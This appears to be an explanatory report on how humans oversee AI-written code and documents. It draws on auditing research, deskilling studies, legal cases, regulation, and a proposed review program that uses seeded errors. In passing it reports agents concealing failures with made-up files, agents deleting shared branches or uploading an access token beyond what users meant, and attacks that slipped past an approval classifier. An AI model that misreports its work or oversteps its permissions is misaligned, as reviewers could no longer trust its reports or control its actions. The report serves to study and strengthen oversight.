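The amount of code also makes review harder. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who reported that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. At 500 lines an hour, reading that much would take 20 to 40 hours. Another developer in the same research described a backlog because the agents wrote code faster than people could review it.

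The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed coped by using shortcuts. Several judged the agent's work by its plan. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. This saves a great deal of reading, but an agent may not follow its plan, however good the plan is. One developer who relied on plans had also seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Users' willingness to reject plans therefore offers limited protection unless something also checks that the agent followed the approved plan.

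Many developers also relied on passing tests, and one argued that if people reviewed the tests thoroughly enough, nobody would need to read the code. That might work for a calculation with a clear specification, but the tests then need the careful review, and the agent may have written them too. Others skimmed the agent's summary or function names for anything odd. Skimming can reveal a function that doesn't belong but is unlikely to reveal that the code fails to subtract a refund.

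The developers also tended to trust the agent more in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This developer was willing to check the work and paid attention to it, but perhaps lacked the skill to judge it, and a log would record a complete review. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the work is correct, but two agents may make the same mistake, especially if they were trained on similar data.

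Not everyone took shortcuts, and some varied their effort sensibly. A developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him or her to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to review fully, not as laziness. That is fair to the developers, but a necessary shortcut can still be unsafe, and then the team may have to produce less code or accept more errors.

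Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same technology company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. People who delegate a whole day's work may check it differently. The researchers also didn't test whether the shortcuts caused developers to miss errors.

Interviews also miss lapses that people don't notice. In the interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one AI user described checking carefully at first and becoming "mindless" once the system seemed to be doing a good job. Another knew they were checking too little and called it a problem of discipline. But a third said that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." A reminder might help this person, but the second user already knew about the problem.

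People may also misjudge how much an AI influenced them. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that analysts followed an agent's randomly assigned preference on 86% of analytical decisions, but only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

### Skill after months of working with AI

Reviewers who rely on AI for months may become less able to find errors without it. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes the study, which covered 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland. The centers introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

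In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences they had measured.

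The researchers did not assign the software at random, so something else may have affected the results. For example, if doctors tended to use the software on patients who were more likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The season or a longer trend could also have played a part, and three months on each side is too short to rule that out.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 millimeters or more.

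| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software, and neither group did detectably worse after losing it than before they had it. Individually, six doctors found fewer polyps after losing the software than before they had used it, five found more, and two stayed about the same.

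The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the software's removal were between 24% lower and 12% higher than at the start. The adjusted estimate from Poland, 31% lower, is outside that range. The studies counted different kinds of growth, so the comparison is rough, but a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely among these doctors.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing could explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor who is used to waiting for the software to mark the screen may search less thoroughly when working without it, then recover the habit after they stop using it altogether. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes traveled less across the screen when they used such software. If this explanation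 is right, the Polish doctors lost attention more than skill, and regular work without AI might restore their attention.

The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so the less experienced ones may have improved with practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors had no detectable gain from the software and may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

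Colonoscopy software also leaves the doctor looking at every image, while a coding agent can take over the whole task, so a developer might lose more skill than these doctors did. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete an initial task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When they later had to extend the code without an agent, most of the advantage disappeared. This shows weaker knowledge of one program rather than a general loss of ability, but a reviewer needs that knowledge to recognize when a later change breaks something.

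### Failures of review that became public

Public failures can show who checked what, which approval logs rarely do. In one of the best documented, the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to the judge's opinion, Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the filing, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without reading the cited decisions. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it said yes. The airline's lawyers looked for the decisions and could not find them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

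LoDuca signed the document without checking its sources. Schwartz had a doubt, but he tried to resolve it by asking the system that had produced the error. A search in a legal database would have given him independent evidence within minutes.

In July 2025 an Australian government department published a report on its welfare compliance system, which it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a law professor at his own university. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte later issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed its use of a language model, and repaid the last installment of its fee. The department said the corrections did not change the recommendations.

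Both Deloitte and the department had a chance to catch the false references before publication. Public accounts contain much more detail about the errors than about the review, so it's unclear whether someone skipped the references, checked only a few or assumed that a colleague had checked them. Each of those failures would need a different remedy.

Companies' own records can cover incidents that never reach the public. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of incidents in which agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. In one example adapted from the log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A reviewer who saw just the delete command might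 have approved it as a reasonable response to the request. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person approved any of these actions, so the log is better evidence of what agents attempt than of how often reviewers fail.

These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar documents or actions people reviewed successfully. Known cases also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. Anyone can show that a cited book doesn't exist, but a misreading of a real book may go unchallenged for years. Errors also come to light only if someone looks for them. The airline's lawyers had a client to defend, and Rudge happened to know the field. To estimate a rate, a court or government department could draw a random sample of documents it had already accepted and check every citation in them, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated a random share of the auditors' measurements.

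## From auditing to AI review: what carries over and how a review programme could use it

Random repeat checks could work on AI-written documents much as they did on pollution readings, but other lessons from auditing may not transfer as easily. For example, a remedy for auditors' fear of losing a client may do little for reviewers who don't have clients.

### How the two jobs compare

Auditors and reviewers of AI output both examine work that is mostly sound but occasionally contains a very damaging error. People thank them for being quick and complain when they hold things up.

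Unlike an audit client, an AI agent can't pay its reviewer or replace her with someone more lenient. The pressure to approve often comes from the reviewer herself, because she asked for the work and wants it finished. She can ask the agent for evidence ten times without damaging a relationship, as an auditor might by pressing a finance director. But the agent's answers may be weak evidence if they come from the system that made the error.

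Reviewers can't assume that an agent's reports are accurate, even though it has no bonus that depends on December's revenue. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by making up files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach. They also warn of a feedback loop that could develop if a developer trains an agent on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favor confident summaries over accurate ones. The agent would then resemble a client who knows which accounts the auditor never checks. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

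Errors can also spread further than in bookkeeping, because copies of a model can make the same mistake at thousands of companies, while a careless bookkeeper makes mistakes at only one. But this repetition also makes past errors easier to find. When a reviewer discovers that an agent tends to leave refunds out of its totals, her company can search all the agent's earlier work for that error, so one catch may be far more useful than it would be in an audit.

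AI review also involves many more decisions than an audit. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" when agents work together.

### Which findings carry over

| Finding in auditing or inspection | Probable cause | Is the cause present in AI review? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors give less credit for a search that finds nothing | They judge the decision by its result | Yes, and most searches will find nothing if the AI is reliable |
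| A low risk rating makes auditors less skeptical | The rating seems to settle the question | Yes, a "low risk" label or a list of passing tests could do the same |
| A good history makes auditors more trusting | Past honesty seems to predict future honesty | Partly, but a new model version makes the history less relevant |
| Returning inspectors cite fewer violations | Friendly relations, or habits about where to look | Only the habits |
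| Auditors whom the polluter pays are lenient | Fear of losing business | No, but a reviewer who wants the work finished has a similar interest |
| Rushed auditors do worse on tasks that need judgment | They complete the visible steps but think less about them | Yes |
| Inspectors cite fewer violations later in the day | Tiredness and hurry | Yes |
| Having to justify a process makes auditors more skeptical | They have to consider contrary evidence | Yes, but only for a few decisions a day |
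| Distrustful auditors suspect fraud more readily | They expect people to lie | Mostly not, since most AI errors involve no deception |

The case for rotation depends on why familiar inspectors do worse. Medical device plants had fewer recalls when a different investigator had inspected them between one investigator's visits. If managers had relaxed because they knew the investigator, rotating AI reviewers would bring no such benefit, because an agent doesn't get to know its reviewer. If the investigator kept looking in the same places, a new reviewer should help by looking elsewhere. The inspection records don't show which cause was responsible, so rotation may help AI reviewers less than it seems to help inspectors.

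A good record can be a better reason to trust an AI tool than to trust a client, because a team can test the tool on hundreds of tasks with known answers, which it could never do with a finance director. But the results apply only to the version of the tool and the kind of task that the team tested.

### Auditors' own rules on AI

Auditors now use AI themselves, so their regulators have had to address automation bias. ISA 220 (Revised), the IAASB's standard on managing the quality of an audit, includes automation bias among the unconscious biases that can weaken an auditor's skepticism. The standard took effect for financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2022.

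IAASB's *Technology Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) gives the example of an auditor who has heard that lumber prices are falling. Her client's costing system shows prices far above last year's, but she accepts them because the system is highly automated and exists to track those costs.

Audit software that proposes a materiality threshold (the size of error that would matter to investors) may require a reason only when the auditor changes the proposal. The IAASB suggests requiring one when she accepts it too. Approval screens for AI agents can have the same imbalance, because approving takes one click while refusing means explaining what to do instead. Requiring a reason for both would correct this, but Ghosh and colleagues got contradictory results when they tested compulsory questions. A company could first try requiring reasons on a few high-stakes approvals.

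The international ethics code for accountants also covers automation bias. According to Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it*, the code treats the bias as a threat to objectivity and requires accountants to have an inquiring mind. Peres Jorge (2026), a director at the ethics board, IESBA, told a conference that revisions on technology took effect in December 2024. IESBA suggests that a financial controller with an inquiring mind might ask how an AI system works and whether anyone has tested it for its intended purpose.

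In March 2026 the UK's Financial Reporting Council published *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, which it calls the first guidance on the subject from any audit regulator. The guidance advises firms to match the amount of human review to the risk that remains after testing and training. Firms may also need to recertify a tool when an update materially changes its performance.

In one of its examples, an imaginary firm uses AI to summarize a client's board minutes. The auditor still has to read the minutes herself. The firm considered a more elaborate system that might have made this unnecessary, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough. Having her read the minutes protects the audit but gives up much of the time a summary could save.

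The FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI mentions automation bias in several places, including the decisions people make when an agent pauses for approval, though a practitioner complains in ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI* that the bias gets "just a single paragraph". The FRC mostly asks firms to make staff aware of the bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. The guidance also suggests that a reviewer could form her own view and compare the AI's output with it, which is more practical.

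The FRC has also decided that some AI output doesn't need human review. An AI tool converted the guidance into a web page, and a notice at the top warns that no person verified the result and refers readers to the official PDF.

*AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the American Institute of CPAs issued advice in October 2026 on how auditors and their clients use AI. In November the IAASB published the first of four guides, none of which adds new requirements. *IAASB issues initial guidance on AI tools in audit quality management* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the guide on using and overseeing AI during an audit should follow in April or May 2027.

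### The oversight duty in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, so that people can oversee them. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output and remain alert to automation bias. They must also be able to stop the system and to "disregard, override or reverse the output" (quoted in Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues' 2026 report on managing the risks of AI agents).

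Most high-risk systems originally had to comply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the deadline to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Because the deadline has moved once, companies should check it before planning around it.

Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but doesn't set a minimum catch rate, so a company could give its reviewers a stop button and training on automation bias, but also far more cases than anyone could read. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticise governance frameworks in general, which barely address whether overseers can realistically do what is asked of them at each decision. Ordinary coding agents usually fall outside the high-risk category, so for most developers Article 14 is a useful model rather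 than a legal duty.

### Two positions on human approval

Anthropic wants software to approve routine actions so that people can concentrate on plans and high-stakes changes. In its auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, the agent tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. The user then sees requests when danger is more likely than usual, which should help because people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common.

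The main evidence for this approach is Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the software did. The software also performed as well late in a session as at the start. Anthropic describes auto mode blocking one of the company's own agents that was about to shut down hundreds of chips during training.

But the software can miss attacks designed to get past it. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

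In Anthropic's experiment, adding the testers as a second check would hardly have helped. They stopped only six of the 116 commands that the software allowed, so the software and testers together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89% for the software alone. If the testers had been as likely to stop these commands as the others, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that get past the software may be the ones that look most innocent to people.

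Software can also be very thorough when a check has a clear answer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer looked for a wrong figure in AI-written drafts about company accounts. The reviewer caught a third of the planted errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. A person who had to look up nine figures in each of several hundred drafts would probably start skipping some.

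Mitchell and colleagues would redesign the work around human attention. Besides rotation, they recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, take enforced breaks and regularly work without AI. The reviewer should not benefit from an approval. Managers should look for signs of fatigue, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. Breaks, rotation and planted errors don't depend on the reviewer noticing that her own judgment has weakened.

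The two positions overlap, because Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for anything that needs no judgment. The positions differ over how automation affects a reviewer left with only the rare, difficult decisions. Anthropic's approach gives her more time for each decision but less everyday contact with the agent's work. According to Bainbridge's irony of automation, that would leave her badly prepared. Neither side has tested this, because Anthropic's experiment used single commands, not plans.

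Anthropic's argument is stronger for routine commands, because people who have stopped reading provide very little protection. Most of the measures that Mitchell and colleagues recommend are worth trying for plans and high-stakes changes, whether people or software approve the routine commands. A flaw in a vendor's approval software could affect all its customers at once, whereas tired reviewers miss different things. A company that adopts automated approval should therefore have people check a random sample of what the software allowed.

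### A program for one team

Suppose six developers at a payments company review 600 AI-written code changes a week, while software approves the agents' routine commands. The developers sort the changes into three tiers.

| Tier | Example | Changes a week | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Wording on a help page | 475 | Automated checks, and a person reads a random 60 for 4 minutes each | 4 |
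| Medium | A new feature for customers | 105 | One reviewer, 20 minutes | 35 |
| High | Code that moves money or deletes records | 20 | Two reviewers, 45 minutes each | 30 |

The tier should depend on fixed rules, such as which folder a change touches, not on the agent's own description of the risk. Bengio and colleagues cite a Singapore government framework that requires human approval in four situations: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits set by the user. They also recommend relaxing approval as an agent shows it is reliable. The team could move a type of change down a tier after a good record, and back up when the vendor replaces the model.

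The sample of low-tier changes tests whether the sorting is safe. If reviewers find no defects in 60 changes, the true defect rate could still be almost 5%. If they still find none after 13 weeks and 780 changes, the rate is probably below 0.4%, or below about 0.55% if they catch only 70% of the defects in those changes.

Each developer reviews for at most two and a half hours a day, which gives the team 75 hours a week, and the three tiers take 69 of them. No experiment supports that exact limit, so the team should adjust it if people catch fewer errors toward the end of their daily review time. The team reviews high-tier changes first each day because food inspectors cited fewer violations as the day went on.

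If the agents' output grows by a quarter, reviewing it will take about 85 hours. The team then has to add reviewers, delay some changes or deliberately accept more risk. Without a limit, people would probably just read faster. A sudden large increase in requests may also be an attack. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers who try to wear reviewers down.

The developers work in pairs on three parts of the product. Every two months, one member of a pair swaps with someone from another pair, so each part keeps a reviewer who knows it. The person who leaves spends a week working with her replacement, who also rereads a few of her recent approvals. In China, audit partners seem to have cleaned up their clients' accounts when they expected a successor to look at them. Each developer also spends half a day every two weeks writing or repairing code without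 AI, which takes the team 12 hours a week.

Developers don't review high-tier work that they requested themselves. A reviewer who holds up a change writes a one-sentence reason. Once a week, the team leader reads a few of these reasons, along with some for high-tier approvals, and judges them before learning what happened next. Suppose a reviewer delayed a change for two hours because its rounding rule looked wrong, but the rule was correct. If her concern was specific and she checked it sensibly, she gets the same credit as if she had found an error. The leader has to do this every week because a single unexpected reward made auditors less likely to pursue the next warning sign.

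The evidence for these elements is uneven. In the table, "AI reviewers" means people who review AI output.

| Element | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automated approval of routine commands | Tested against AI reviewers | Stopped 89% of dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for people |
| Sorting work into risk tiers | Untested as a system | Follows from the model of costs and error rates |
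| Daily limit on reviewing | Untested | Scrutiny fell with workload among inspectors, and seemed to fall among AI reviewers |
| Rotation with a handover | Tested elsewhere, in records only | Good results for device inspections, mixed results for audit partners |
| Practice without AI | Tested elsewhere | Ten minutes of manual monitoring helped people in a flight simulation |
| Separating requester and reviewer | Tested elsewhere, combined with other changes | False reports fell by about 80% in Gujarat |
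| Regular credit for reasonable doubt | Tested elsewhere | Helped accounting students, but not tested on practicing auditors |
| Judging reasons before the result is known | Untested | A response to the outcome effect |
| Seeded errors as a measure | Tested on AI reviewers | Many experiments use them, but over short periods |
| Seeded errors to maintain attention | Tested elsewhere | Helped in a letter search, but did not beat a second reader in breast screening |

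### How many seeded errors the team needs

Suppose the team plants 30 errors in medium-tier changes and the reviewers catch 21, or 70%. With so few planted errors, the 95% interval for the true catch rate is wide, from about 52% to 83%, so the reviewers may be missing anywhere from one in six defects to nearly half.

A change over time is even harder to measure. If the catch rate falls from 70% to 50%, the number of seeds the team needs in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall is

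(1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5))² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

The 0.6 is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a change that did not happen to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detecting a real one. With 30 seeds per period, the team would miss this fall about two times in three. Detecting a smaller fall, from 70% to 60%, would take about 356 seeds per period.

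The team could plant 93 seeds in a quarter at about seven a week, which would take a little over two hours of reviewing. Each developer would see only about 15. A developer who caught 11 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 48% to 89%. The seeds can therefore show that the whole team has become less careful, but not which developer has.

Seeds also make defects more common. Seven seeds a week would be about 6% of the medium-tier changes. If only 1% of the real changes were defective, most of the defects reviewers saw would be seeds, and reviewers would probably catch a higher share of defects than they would without seeds.

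### Seeds that are too easy, resented or released

The difficulty of the planted errors can affect the catch rate more than changes in the reviewers do. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an experiment in which education experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. A manager who switched from subtle errors to obvious ones could therefore report a large improvement even if the reviewers had not changed. She should draw each period's planted errors at random from the same pool, and replace any that reviewers have already seen with others of similar difficulty.

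Subtle seeded errors are harder to write than obvious ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) inserted 100 errors into ten scientific papers, and AI models caught the first versions immediately. To make harder ones, the researchers had to delete text as well as add mistakes. In one case they removed the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. A payments team could delete the lines of code that stop a customer from claiming the same refund twice. It should run every seeded error through its automated checks first and keep only those the checks miss, so that the results measure the reviewers and not the software.

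The team also needs to know how often reviewers reject sound work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on a clean copy of each paper as well as copies with subtle, clear and blatant errors. It warns that its planted errors may not match the mix that occurs naturally. The team can reduce this problem by basing its planted errors on defects it has already found in its own products.

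Reviewers may resent the seeds, especially if they find out about them by accident. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that a company could later use the data to judge their performance. Reviewers might then concentrate on spotting seeds and neglect everything else. The team leader should tell reviewers in advance that seeds exist, reveal each seed right after the reviewer's decision, and keep individual results out of pay and promotion decisions, for which they are too imprecise. None of the experiments described here measured how seeds affect morale over months.

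The worst outcome is that a seeded error reaches customers. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment could never run, but seeded code is harder to isolate because a colleague may copy it or build on it before anyone removes it. The team can restrict seeds to separate copies that the release system can't accept, and have the system check every release against a list of seeds. The team should test this block with a harmless seed before planting a dangerous one. If a hospital or a law firm can't guarantee that a seed will stay out of a patient's record or a court filing, it should use old cases in a separate exercise. Reviewers will know that the exercise is a test, so their catch rate will probably be higher than on an ordinary day.
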